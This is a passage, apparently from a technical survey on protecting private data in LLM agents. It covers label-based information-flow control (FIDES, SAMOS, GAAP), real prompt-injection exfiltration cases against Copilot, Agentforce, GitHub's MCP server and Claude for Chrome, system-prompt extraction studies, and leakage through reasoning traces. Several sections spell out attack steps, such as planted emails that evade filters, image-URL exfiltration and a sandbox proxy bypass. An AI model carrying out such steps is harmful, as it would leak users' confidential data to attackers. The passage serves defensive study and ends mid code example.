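In FIDES, the branching happens inside the planning model, so an interpreter cannot examine the paths the model did not take. Costa and colleagues therefore aim for explicit secrecy rather than noninterference. They argue that noninterference would in effect forbid any action that could change public data after any action that might read a secret. For example, an assistant that had opened one private file could not update a public web page for the rest of the task.

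Their definition applies to the data that the tools store. Let d₁ be that data at the start of a run, and let g be the combined effect of the run's tool calls on it. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every d₂ that agrees with d₁ on all public items:

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

The same sequence of calls must result in the same public data, whatever the secrets were. Like Schoepe and colleagues' original definition, this one does not cover leaks through the choice of calls, timing, or the size of network messages.

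The definition also fixes each call's arguments to those of the original run, so the formal property adds little protection for text that passes through the model. If the model reads a phrase in the design document and types it into an email, the phrase is part of a fixed argument, and the property does not cover the leak. The labels and checks do cover it, because everything the model writes carries the context label.

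Neither covers the meetings that Jane's assistant removed from the shared calendar. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the policy for cancelling a calendar event checked only whether the context was trusted, so a private message from a trusted colleague could prompt a cancellation. *Ghost in the Agent* tested FIDES on 40 implicit flows, and FIDES missed 23.

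## 2025 and 2026: leaks in products and narrower access

Researchers tested CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS in simulated offices and banks. Over the same two years, security companies found ways to get confidential data out of assistants that businesses were already using. Their reports describe routes that the products' designers had overlooked, some of which would have been hard to cover with labels too.

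### EchoLeak: an image in the reply

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's work. It searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and chats, and adds what it finds to the model's context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how researchers at Aim Security stole data from that context with a single email:

1. The attacker emails the victim. The instructions in the message read as if they were meant for a human recipient and never mention an AI, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions lets them through.
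2. The user later asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. To make this more likely, the team repeated the instructions under many headings, such as staff induction and leave, so that the email would match many different questions.
3. Following the instructions, the model adds an image to its reply and puts the most sensitive item in its context into the image's web address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
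4. The user's browser tries to load the image. Copilot's page had a list of sites that images could come from, and the attacker's server was not on it. Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams delivered the secret to the attacker.

The user did not have to open the email or click anything. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the reply did not show where the image had come from.

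According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft reportedly began stripping images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content and added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. According to exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, customers had nothing to install and nobody had exploited the flaw.

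### ForcedLeak: a trusted address for sale

Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents on a company's customer records. The security company Noma found that an attacker could reach those records through a public web form for sales enquiries. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker hides instructions in an enquiry. When an employee asks the agent to process it, the agent gathers customer data and sends it out in a web request.

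Salesforce had a list of trusted addresses that should have stopped the request. But according to Noma's account in Salesforce Ben, one address on the list had expired and anyone could buy it, so an attacker could have owned a destination that Salesforce's software already trusted.

According to Nudge Security, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and by 8 September Salesforce had recovered the address and begun blocking agents from using any address not on an approved list. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying that the services underneath Agentforce would enforce the list, so the restriction would not depend on the model.

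### GitHub: the exit was the user's own project

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Agents can work on these repositories through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) traces an attack that researchers demonstrated on this server in 2025.

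A user gives an agent an access key to both public and private repositories and asks it to deal with the open issues in a public one. Anyone can file an issue there, and an attacker has used one to request a description of the project's author and the author's other work. The agent reads the private repositories, finds personal information and adds it to the public project's front page.

The agent wrote to the repository that the user had asked it to work on, using a tool it needed for the job, so a list of approved destinations would not have helped.

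GitHub and Microsoft have since added optional labels to the server's results. The labels mark material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private repositories as private and trusted. Once an agent has read both kinds, its context is labelled untrusted and private, and a policy can stop it from posting publicly. An agent that works only on public or only on private repositories can finish without interruption.

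### SearchLeak and ReLeak: more ways out of Copilot

In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another leak in Copilot that the security company Varonis had discovered. One click on a link exposed emails, login codes and meeting details. The link's address contained a request, and Copilot acted on it as if the user had typed it. TechRadar reports that a timing flaw in how Copilot displayed its answer then let the data out through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft patched the flaw that month.

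By August, the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, was reporting three more leaks to Microsoft, one of them through Bing again. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, made them public on 3 December. All three began, like EchoLeak, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering a legitimate question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, and Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, give the details:

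| Way out | How the data left | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Copilot put the data in an image's address, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server | 15 November 2026 |
| Generated file | Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and a background service requested the link | 11 November 2026 |
| Code interpreter | Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to the attacker's server | 17 September 2026 |

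The browser's rules applied to the image but not to the request that Microsoft's own service made afterwards. With the generated files, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, without the user opening the file. This apparently happened because the service was checking the file's links.

The code interpreter was supposed to have no outside connection. The researchers got around this restriction by deleting settings that tell programs to send their traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that can control it. A program can ignore such settings, so a reliable block has to be in the network itself.

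Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

### Which label checks would have stopped them

Applying FIDES's two checks to these cases gives mixed results:

| Leak | Check that would have stopped it | What the designers would have had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and ReLeak's image | Confidentiality, because an outsider may not read the data in the address | Counting an image as a message to outsiders even when a Microsoft service fetches it |
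| ForcedLeak | Confidentiality, because the customer records would go to an outside server | Not treating every address on the trusted list as internal |
| GitHub | Either check | Knowing which repositories are private |
| SearchLeak | Confidentiality | Not relying on the integrity check, which would pass if the text in the link counted as the user's own message |
| ReLeak's generated file | Confidentiality, but only if it covers links inside files | Recognising that a file saved to the user's own storage can still send data out |
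| ReLeak's code interpreter | Integrity, because an untrusted email prompted the code | Not relying on the confidentiality check, which would pass if the designers believed the interpreter was sealed off |

The generated file is the hardest case. When Copilot saved it, only the user could read it, so a check on that action would have found nothing wrong. The link-checking service sent the data later, outside the agent's loop. Copilot could have prevented this by treating each link in the file as a public message. Alternatively, the file could have kept its label and the service could have enforced it.

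Microsoft suggests treating links to hosts outside an approved list as public channels. That rule alone would have missed EchoLeak because Teams was on the list.

### What an incident can show

A working attack proves that data could get from a private store to an outsider, but not how often this happens. Aim, Cato, Noma and Varonis sell security products, and they study well-known systems where flaws attract attention. Researchers disclosed at least five leaks in Microsoft's Copilot products between June 2025 and December 2026. These include Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version that The Next Web describes, and CoSnitch, which appears in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The number shows that fixing one exit does not prevent the next leak, but it also depends on how many people were looking for leaks.

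Severity scores do not measure frequency either. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft lowered its score because the victim had to click, while the database's assessors assumed no click was necessary.

Vendors' statements that nobody exploited a flaw are somewhat reassuring, since vendors can search their own logs. Customers have less evidence. In EchoLeak, for example, the request went to a Microsoft address and the reply did not reveal the email, so a victim would probably have seen at most a broken image.

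### The lethal trifecta

These thefts have the same three ingredients, which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies as:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside.

Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft. An agent with no private data has nothing for an attacker to steal. If the agent reads nothing an attacker could have written, the attacker cannot give it instructions. If it cannot communicate with the outside, it may still follow the attacker's instructions, but it cannot send the attacker any data.

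Willison lists 14 earlier cases in commercial products, from April 2023 to February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. People who connect an agent to tools from several suppliers lack that protection, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination. One tool can also supply all three ingredients, as GitHub's server did. An email tool comes close, since it holds private messages and anyone can send it new ones.

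In a label system, the trifecta occurs when an agent whose context is labelled (untrusted, private) takes an action that outsiders can observe. The system can let an agent have all three abilities and intervene only when a task combines them.

Removing an ingredient prevents theft by an outsider, but not every leak. Alex's assistant could still tell Marco the sales figures if it had only private data and a way to send it.

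### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a similar rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes things or communicates externally.

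An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Property C is broader than the third part of Willison's trifecta because it includes actions that can do harm without revealing anything, such as deleting a file.

Jane's assistant needs all three because it reads papers from the web, opens a confidential document and sends an email. Meta's rule allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a session, so the assistant could search the web first and then lose its outside connections before it opens the design document. As with Weissman's high-water mark, the restriction only tightens. Jane would then approve the email to Omar herself.

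The rule is easy to apply because a designer only has to know what the agent can do. But it treats an email to Omar and an email to the attacker as the same kind of action, whereas a reader set would distinguish them. Two properties can also be enough to do harm, since an agent with A and C but no private data could follow a planted instruction to post spam under its user's name.

### Giving an agent less to work with

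Access scoping limits in advance which data, tools and destinations an agent can reach. A designer can apply it in several places.

**Permissions for each task.** Progent checks every tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments, so a rule for Jane's task might allow email only to Omar. A language model can draft the rules from the user's request, and ordinary software enforces them. MiniScope, another research system, finds the smallest set of permissions that a task's tool calls require and prompts the user to grant them, much as a phone does before an app uses the camera. If the GitHub agent had been given access to only the public repository, it could not have read the private ones.

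Salesforce now requires an administrator to approve every external URL that an agent generates or calls. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* points out that this can break some agents, including those that link to another company's documentation or display images hosted elsewhere.

Anthropic launched its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in 2025. Users granted it permissions site by site, and Anthropic blocked it from some categories of site, such as financial services. The agent can also ask before it acts, but that protection depends on knowing who is giving the instructions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a way for other browser extensions to fake a user's click. The fake click started one of nine built-in tasks and could make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated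 the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the material silently.

**Restricted modes.** OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in early 2026. Among other limits, it restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request to an outside site. A stored page may still contain planted instructions, but the agent cannot obey an instruction to load an address that belongs to the attacker.

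### Where fixed limits fail

A list of approved destinations treats all requests to the same place alike. If a search engine is on the list, an agent can send it either a harmless query about heat pumps or a phrase from Jane's design document.

The product leaks depended on this weakness. Teams and Bing were legitimate services that would pass a request on to someone else. The GitHub project was a legitimate place to write, but not for private information. Shortening the list would have interfered with ordinary work.

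OpenAI's safeguard for links checks the full address rather than just the site. Its agent loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that address on the public web. If an attacker gets the agent to add the title of Jane's document to an address, the crawler will almost certainly not have seen the resulting address, so the agent will not load it without a warning.

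This stops data that travels inside an address, but the choice of which address to open can carry data too. An attacker could publish 26 ordinary pages, one for each letter, wait for the crawler to find them, and then instruct an agent to open them in the order that spells out a password, and every address would be public. Lampson's program worked the same way, opening and closing files to send one bit at a time.

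A label check would block these requests because the agent's context contains the password. It would also block later, harmless searches unless the system had kept the password in a variable.

### Labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on 20 May 2026. It is an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker's report tells it to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. If the developer lets the main model read the report directly, the labels change as follows:

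| Action | Result | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bug report | Allowed | (untrusted, public) |
| Read the password file | Allowed | (untrusted, private) |
| Post a public comment | Blocked, because the context is private | (untrusted, private) |
| Change a file in the project | Blocked, because the context is untrusted | (untrusted, private) |

If the agent had read only the bug report, it could still have posted a comment, because it would have had nothing private to reveal.

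The framework carries the labels from step to step and runs the checks. The developer has to provide the rest:

- a label for the results of each data source;
- the highest confidentiality level that each outgoing tool may handle;
- a list of tools that must not run in an untrusted context;
- a second model, with no tools, to read untrusted text.

By default, the framework stores untrusted results as variables and hides them from the main model. This requires extra model calls, and the main model has to work from summaries. A developer can also send blocked calls to a person for approval, but the protection then depends on how carefully that person reviews them.

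The framework also has a riskier default, which treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. In the example, an unlabelled password file would leave the context at (untrusted, public), so the comment would go out. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled tools as untrusted. That would make it harder for planted text to pass as trusted, but it would not protect the passwords unless unlabelled data also counted as private.

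The release labels data as public, private or user identity, the level for the most sensitive personal data. None of these levels can restrict Jane's design document to Jane and Omar. If her mail tool accepts private data, it can send the document to anyone, but if it accepts only public data, it can't send Omar the summary.

Microsoft's separate MCP gateway, which it has released as open source for experiments, supports reader sets. In one example, an agent tries to post a message in a Teams channel. If the context is untrusted, the policy looks up the channel's current members and compares them with the people allowed to read the message. If some members are not allowed to read it, the system names them and asks the user whether to proceed. Because the lookup uses current membership, it catches people who joined too recently to appear on a fixed list. In a trusted context, the policy lets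 the message through without comparing the lists, so it would not catch an agent that mistakenly shares the message with people who aren't allowed to read it.

Writing labels for every tool is a lot of work, so Microsoft also proposes inferring some of them from descriptions that MCP tools can already include. A tool that only reads from a closed system could always run. A tool that reads from the open web could run only if everything in the request was public, which would keep the design document's wording out of Jane's searches. A tool that can destroy data would need a person's approval. Results from the open web would count as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login would count as private.

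### SAMOS: a label for each tool

Ntousakis simplified the labelling further in SAMOS, a system for MCP that labels tools rather than individual pieces of data. The tool's developer or the organisation's administrator gives each tool one label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for the places it writes to. Both labels are either high or low. All calls go through a gateway, which tracks the confidentiality of the session and enforces the policy, so the agent needs no changes.

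A developer can also list the network addresses, folders, environment variables, other programs and software libraries that a tool needs. An administrator can turn this list into restrictions on the container, the isolated environment in which the tool runs. A calculator, for example, would get no access to the network or to files.

In the GitHub attack, the agent first reads a public issue, which makes the session low. The gateway then blocks the agent when it tries to open a private repository, following Bell–LaPadula's rule that a low subject cannot read a high object. Microsoft's policy for the same attack lets the agent read the private repository but blocks the public post.

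The difference affects honest users. A programmer might want an agent to read a public bug report and then fix the same bug in a private repository, without publishing anything. Microsoft's policy would allow this, but SAMOS, as Ntousakis applies it to the GitHub case, would stop the agent at the second step. Ntousakis suggests that an agent working at the high level could get public information from a second agent in a separate low session.

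One label per tool also fails when a tool can read both public and private repositories, as GitHub's does. The developer can either make the tool report the confidentiality of each result, which brings back labels on data, or split it into a public tool and a private one. SAMOS also assumes that the tools are trustworthy. Ntousakis tested it only on the GitHub attack, so nobody has yet measured how much ordinary work it would block. Someone would have to label the tools on more than 16,000 registered MCP servers by hand.

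## 2023 to 2026: hidden prompts and reasoning traces

Labels on files and tools cover what an agent fetches, but not its system prompt or reasoning trace. Many products hide both from users, though this doesn't guarantee that they stay private.

### How well system prompts stay hidden

Some developers hide their system prompts for commercial reasons, since the prompt may be most of what distinguishes a product built on a model that anyone can rent. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how easily a user could recover a hidden prompt. They took prompts from three collections, gave each to a model as its secret, and sent up to 105 short requests, such as asking the model to repeat the conversation. A second model then picked the reply most likely to be genuine. Consistency between replies suggests that the prompt is real, because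 invented prompts tend to vary between attempts.

The team counted a prompt as recovered if the guess contained at least 90% of it. They recovered 86% of the prompts from GPT-4 and 95% from the largest Llama 2 chat model. The lowest rate among the 11 models was 68%, for Alpaca-7B. Markers separate the system prompt from the user's message in GPT-4 and Llama 2, but they didn't prevent the leaks. Some commercial chatbots had filters that blocked English replies containing the prompt, but asking for a translation got around them.

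Later success rates are harder to interpret. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent extracted prompts from all 41 commercial models it tried. For most of the models, the researchers had no real prompt to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if different ways of asking produced similar answers. Only about 2% of the extracted texts were word for word, and 68% were loose descriptions of the model's identity and general principles, which a model could write from its training without having a hidden prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer.

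Zheng and colleagues also ran a smaller test with prompts they knew. They scored how close each extracted text was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Model | No protection | Told not to reveal the prompt | Told how extraction attacks work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
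| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

Telling a model to keep the prompt secret lowered the average by 6% and did not help Claude. Giving a detailed description of known attacks lowered the average by 18%.

Similarity scores can mislead. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the real prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and the extracted version tells it to refuse. The wrong version scored higher than a correct paraphrase on four common measures because it shared more words with the original.

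Li and colleagues also found that an older attack did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to the 4,000 or more of some commercial products. It also did worse when software removed the model's reasoning and tool records and returned only the final answer. But the team then built a stronger attack. On six agents that operate phones, websites and computers, it recovered prompts about 12% more faithfully than earlier methods.

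### Why security guidance treats the prompt as public

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, advises developers not to rely on hiding the system prompt. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who learns the figure gains little if the bank's own software enforces the limit. But if only the prompt enforces it, a customer can exceed the limit by talking the model out of the rule, even without having seen the prompt.

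OWASP therefore recommends keeping passwords and permissions in systems the model cannot read, and having those systems enforce the rules. It also notes that users can work out many of a prompt's rules by watching what the model does and refuses to do. This is an implicit flow, which hiding the prompt's wording does not stop.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of risks in September. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP renamed this category "hidden context exposure" and widened it to any context that users aren't supposed to see. That includes tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. SecureFlag advises designers to assume that attackers can discover all of this hidden context.

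The arithmetic of labels leads to similar advice. Suppose the developer of Jane's assistant labels the system prompt so that only the developer may read it. The prompt is part of every model call, so once the assistant opens the design document, the context has this reader set:

{developer} ∩ {Jane, Omar} = nobody

The assistant could not show its answer even to Jane. To make it usable, the developer would have to declassify every reply, and something would have to check whether each reply revealed the prompt. Costa and colleagues avoid this problem in FIDES by treating the system prompt and tool descriptions as public, which is safe as long as they contain no secrets. A database password, for example, can stay in the tool's software, which adds it to the request after the model calls the tool. GAAP, a system from 2026, similarly keeps users' private data out of prompts.

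FIDES also treats the user's messages as public by default, which is harder to defend. If Jane asks for papers "similar to our unannounced battery design", the context is still labelled public when the assistant writes its first search, so the checks would let it send those words to the search company. FIDES allows a stricter label on a user's message, but someone has to recognise that the message needs one.

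### *Leaky Thoughts*

Developers can choose what to put in a system prompt. They have much less control over what a model writes in its reasoning trace.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 8 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Some were ordinary language models, which the team tested with and without a request to think step by step. Others were reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learn to write a long trace before answering. The team used only open models, partly because many closed ones do not reveal their raw traces.

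They ran two kinds of test:

- **Probing.** The team rebuilt the AirGapAgent test, whose original data was not available. The new version has 4,160 questions. In each, the model sees an invented person's whole profile and a task, and must decide whether to share one detail. The prompt told reasoning models to use placeholders instead of real details in their traces.
- **Agent tasks.** In AgentDAM, an existing benchmark, a model works through tasks on simulated versions of a shop, Reddit and the programming site GitLab, taking up to ten actions. The test checks whether any action reveals private data that the task does not need.

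In the probing test, the reasoning models mostly did not follow the instruction about placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 used them in 5.4% of its traces, and the other seven models in about 1% or less. The share of traces that contained at least one real detail ranged from 19% for s1 to 78% for its successor, s1.1, and was between 49% and 55% for the remaining six models.

Green and colleagues read 100 of these traces to find out why. In about three quarters, the model had written down the detail it was considering. When asked about the user's age, for instance, the model stated the age and then discussed whether to share it.

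Reasoning usually helped models complete their tasks, but its effect on what they disclosed was mixed. The plain version of Qwen 2.5 32B avoided improper disclosures on 95% of the probing questions, while four reasoning models built from it did so on 68% to 92%. For the small Llama 3.1 model, the figure rose from 64% to 72% with reasoning. In the agent tasks, the reasoning models based on Qwen 2.5 32B did slightly better than the plain version.

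The team then tested whether thinking for longer would help. They gave three reasoning models 640 of the questions and controlled the length of each trace. If a model tried to stop early, the software replaced its stop signal with a phrase such as "But, wait". When the trace reached the limit, the software ended it and let the model answer. Raising the limit from 175 to 1,050 tokens had these effects on average:

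- The share of answers with no improper disclosure rose by 9.85 percentage points.
- The share of traces that used at least one private detail rose by 12.35 points.

Green and colleagues suggest that the added phrases made the models reconsider their decisions and become less likely to share anything. Two of the three models also withheld more details that they should have shared. Each reconsideration gave the model another chance to write the private detail in its trace. The method may exaggerate the caution, because "But, wait" prompts a model to reconsider a decision to share. A model that reasons for longer without those phrases might behave differently.

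A private detail in a trace does harm only if someone other than the user can read it, and the study found two ways this can happen. First, models sometimes kept reasoning in the answer itself, in 5.55% of outputs on average and 26.4% for s1. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a restaurant the user's age, then began reasoning again in its reply and mentioned that the user was 41.

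Second, an attacker could ask the model for its reasoning trace. The team added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to repeat its reasoning, and compared the result with a similar attack on the system prompt. In 24.7% of cases on average, the attack on the reasoning revealed at least one private detail that the attack on the system prompt did not.

### Secrets that the model works out

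Traces can also contain private facts that aren't written in any file. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant preparing an expense report for its user's manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the same lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. Together these suggest that the user is looking for another job, and the assistant says so in the report.

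The team invented 1,000 tasks like this one, none of which involves an attacker. Each task requires information from two to five tools, and each tool's result also contains one piece of a secret that the task doesn't need. The model chooses from six tools and then writes its answer using stored results.

With reasoning turned off, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the secret in 88.6% of their answers. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the secret had two pieces to combine to 93.4% when it had five.

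The team reran four of the models with reasoning turned on. Leakage in their answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but 82.4% of the traces contained the secret. The 4,000 runs divide like this:

| Where the secret appeared | Runs |
|---|---|
| In both the trace and the answer | 2,855 |
| Only in the trace | 440 |
| Only in the answer | 402 |
| In neither | 303 |

In 440 runs (11.0% of the total), the secret appeared only in the trace, so hiding the trace would have kept it from the reader. In the 2,855 runs in the first row, the answer also revealed the secret.

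Qiao and colleagues designed the tasks so that the pieces of information would reveal more when combined, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often this happens in everyday use. A language model judged the answers, and a second model reviewed its decisions. People who checked a sample of the benchmark agreed with the models' judgements of task completion and leakage about 90% of the time.

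Whether labels would prevent such a leak depends on who may read the sources. If only the user may read the search history, anything the model writes after reading it has the same restriction, so the report cannot go to the manager without approval. But if the manager may read each of the four sources separately, the join of their labels lets the manager read the conclusion too. As with Denning's names and salaries, someone would have to predict which ordinary facts will become sensitive together and protect the combination in advance.

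### What FIDES's proof leaves out

Costa and colleagues assume that an attacker can tamper with the data that tools read and observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot directly see what the model receives or writes. They formalize the model's response as either a tool call or a message to the user, with no separate place for a reasoning trace. Their definition of explicit secrecy compares only the data that tools store.

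These assumptions suit an assistant whose reasoning stays private. They fail if the product shows the trace on a shared screen, saves it in a log that support staff can open, or sends it to another agent. A secret could leak by any of these routes even if the proof is valid.

FIDES normally runs its checks just before tool calls and doesn't check what the agent tells its user. This makes sense when a user reads an answer about her own document, but a customer-service agent may be talking to a stranger. Costa and colleagues note that a system can also check replies where this matters. Their agent loop already labels the final reply, so the application only has to check whether that label allows everyone who will receive the reply to see it.

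The same rules extend to traces. Let ℓ be the context label when the model writes a trace. Like everything else the model writes, the trace gets the label ℓ. The rest follows from the join:

- **Returning the trace to the context:** ℓ ⊕ ℓ = ℓ, so the trace does not make the context any more restricted than it already was.
- **Summarising it:** the summary gets ℓ joined with the labels of anything else the summariser read. If the only other input was a public instruction, the result is still ℓ.
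- **Saving it in a log:** the entry keeps the label ℓ.
- **Sending it to another agent:** if the second agent's context label is m, it becomes m ⊕ ℓ.
- **Showing it to a person:** that person must be in the reader set of ℓ.

For Jane's assistant, the labels depend on when the model writes the trace and whether the system uses variables:

| Trace | Label |
|---|---|
| Planning the first search | (trusted, everyone) |
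| After reading the papers | (untrusted, everyone) |
| After also reading the design document | (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}) |
| After also reading the budget note | (untrusted, {Jane}) |
| With variables: the planner's trace at every step | (trusted, everyone) |
| With variables: the quarantined model's trace as it compares PAPERS and DESIGN | (untrusted, {Jane, Omar}) |

Variables also help here by keeping the private documents from the planner. Its trace can therefore go to more people, while the sensitive comparison stays in a separate trace with its own label. The planner's trace can be only as public as Jane's request, so if the request is mislabeled, the trace is too.

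Each log entry needs its own label. If a log contains one trace that only Jane may read and another that only Priya may read, a single label for the whole file would allow nobody to read it. A company might then be tempted to ignore the labels and let all its support staff read the log.

The integrity label must also stay attached when the trace is sent to another agent. Suppose the model quotes the paper's hidden line in its reasoning trace, and the assistant sends that trace to a second agent. If the second agent receives the trace as trusted, the attacker's instruction will look like a request from the assistant. Labelling the trace untrusted lets the second agent's integrity check block any consequential action the line prompts.

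### Protecting traces

Labels determine who may read a trace, but a company must still decide what to do with it. The simplest option is to hide it. The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this makes attacks harder, but the contents of a hidden trace can still leak into an answer, as they did in *Leaky Thoughts*. Hiding the trace also removes one way for users to see why an agent did something. And if a customer pays for reasoning by the token, the bill still reveals the trace's length. Billing was one of Lampson's original escape routes.

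A summary of the trace would give users some explanation without the full text. But models don't reliably leave secrets out of summaries, as tests with the ConfAIde meeting transcripts showed. A summary should therefore keep the trace's label unless the system tightly limits its form. The agent could, for example, choose from eight fixed status messages, such as "searching" or "comparing documents". Each message would carry at most three bits, but it would tell the user very little.

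Encryption protects stored copies from people without the key. Codex, for example, keeps an encrypted record when it shortens a long conversation. But the model needs readable text to continue its work, so encryption does not stop it from repeating a secret in its next message. Anyone with the key can read the trace, so the key should go only to people in the reader set. Engineers without the key will find the agent's mistakes harder to diagnose.

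Deleting a trace leaves less for an attacker to extract later. The standard prompt format for DeepSeek's reasoning models already removes earlier reasoning before the conversation goes back to the model, and Green and colleagues had to change the format for some of their experiments. The remaining context still needs protection after deletion, because it may include the design document, and anything the model wrote with the trace's help keeps its label. The agent may also have to repeat work, and the company loses a record that could explain a mistake. Safety reviewers need to read traces to detect misbehaviour, so they must be among the authorised readers.

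A system can also remove private details from a trace before the model uses it to answer. Green and colleagues tried this with eight reasoning models. Their software paused each model at the end of its trace, replaced every personal detail it found with a placeholder, and let the model continue. On average, the share of answers with no improper disclosure rose by 3.13 percentage points, but the share of appropriate details that the models supplied fell by 8.13 points. Disclosure by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did not change, and a further experiment showed that these two tended to take personal details from the original prompt instead of the trace.

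The method also suited profiles made up of separate entries, such as a name or phone number. But Jane's assistant might describe the most valuable part of the design without using any word that a personal-data detector would recognise.

Better instructions have a limited effect. Qiao and colleagues tried three prompts that told models to avoid unnecessary disclosures. With reasoning on, the best of these reduced leakage in answers from 81.4% to 69.8%, while the task completion rate fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. With reasoning off, leakage stayed above 86% with every prompt.

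They also trained one model, Qwen3-32B, to leave out private conclusions, first on examples of tasks completed safely and then on pairs of answers in which one was safer or more useful than the other. On 500 new tasks, training reduced leakage from 78.4% to 64.8%, compared with 74.0% for the best of the three prompts. Completion fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse.

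The trained model was tested only with reasoning turned off, so the results don't show whether its traces would contain fewer secrets. Training a model to keep private facts out of its trace could make the trace a less complete record of why the agent acted. The trained model still revealed the secret in almost two thirds of its answers, so its traces would need the same labels as any other model's.

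## 2026: following private data across sessions, files and services

In many agent systems, labels last for only one conversation. If Jane's assistant saves its comparison to a file, the text stays on her disk after the session ends, but the label saying that only she and Omar may read it disappears. A week later, in a new session, the assistant can open the file as ordinary text and send it to anyone. Labels can also disappear when the agent saves a fact in memory, or when it uploads a document to an outside service and later downloads it.

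Under FIDES's rules, data that a tool writes takes the label of the tool call. But some part of the system has to store that label with the data and restore it later. *Ghost in the Agent* gives an example using Mem0, a memory store for agents. On the first day, the agent saves a note containing a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million for a project. On the fourth day, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and includes the figure. FIDES misses this flow because its labels from the first session are gone. NeuroTaint detects it because it saves labels with the note, but it examines logs after the fact, so it cannot stop the report from going out.

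*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), a position paper, argues that without mandatory labels on memory, data leaks between sessions by default, because nothing separates one user's preferences from a group's sensitive plans. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey, adds that current defences typically check a memory entry when the agent writes it but not when the agent reuses it. One bad entry can therefore affect many later sessions.

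Three systems from 2026 make labels last longer. GAAP tracks private data through outside services, SPA through saved results, and FLOWSH through files.

### GAAP: a record of who already has what

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, April 2026) introduced GAAP. GAAP makes the unusually pessimistic assumption that an attacker may read everything the model receives, control everything it writes, and run some of the services the agent uses. GAAP therefore keeps private values from the model unless the user agrees to share them.

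In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to check in for a flight. The model writes a plan, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
birth_date = private_data("date of birth")
rewards    = private_data("airline rewards number")
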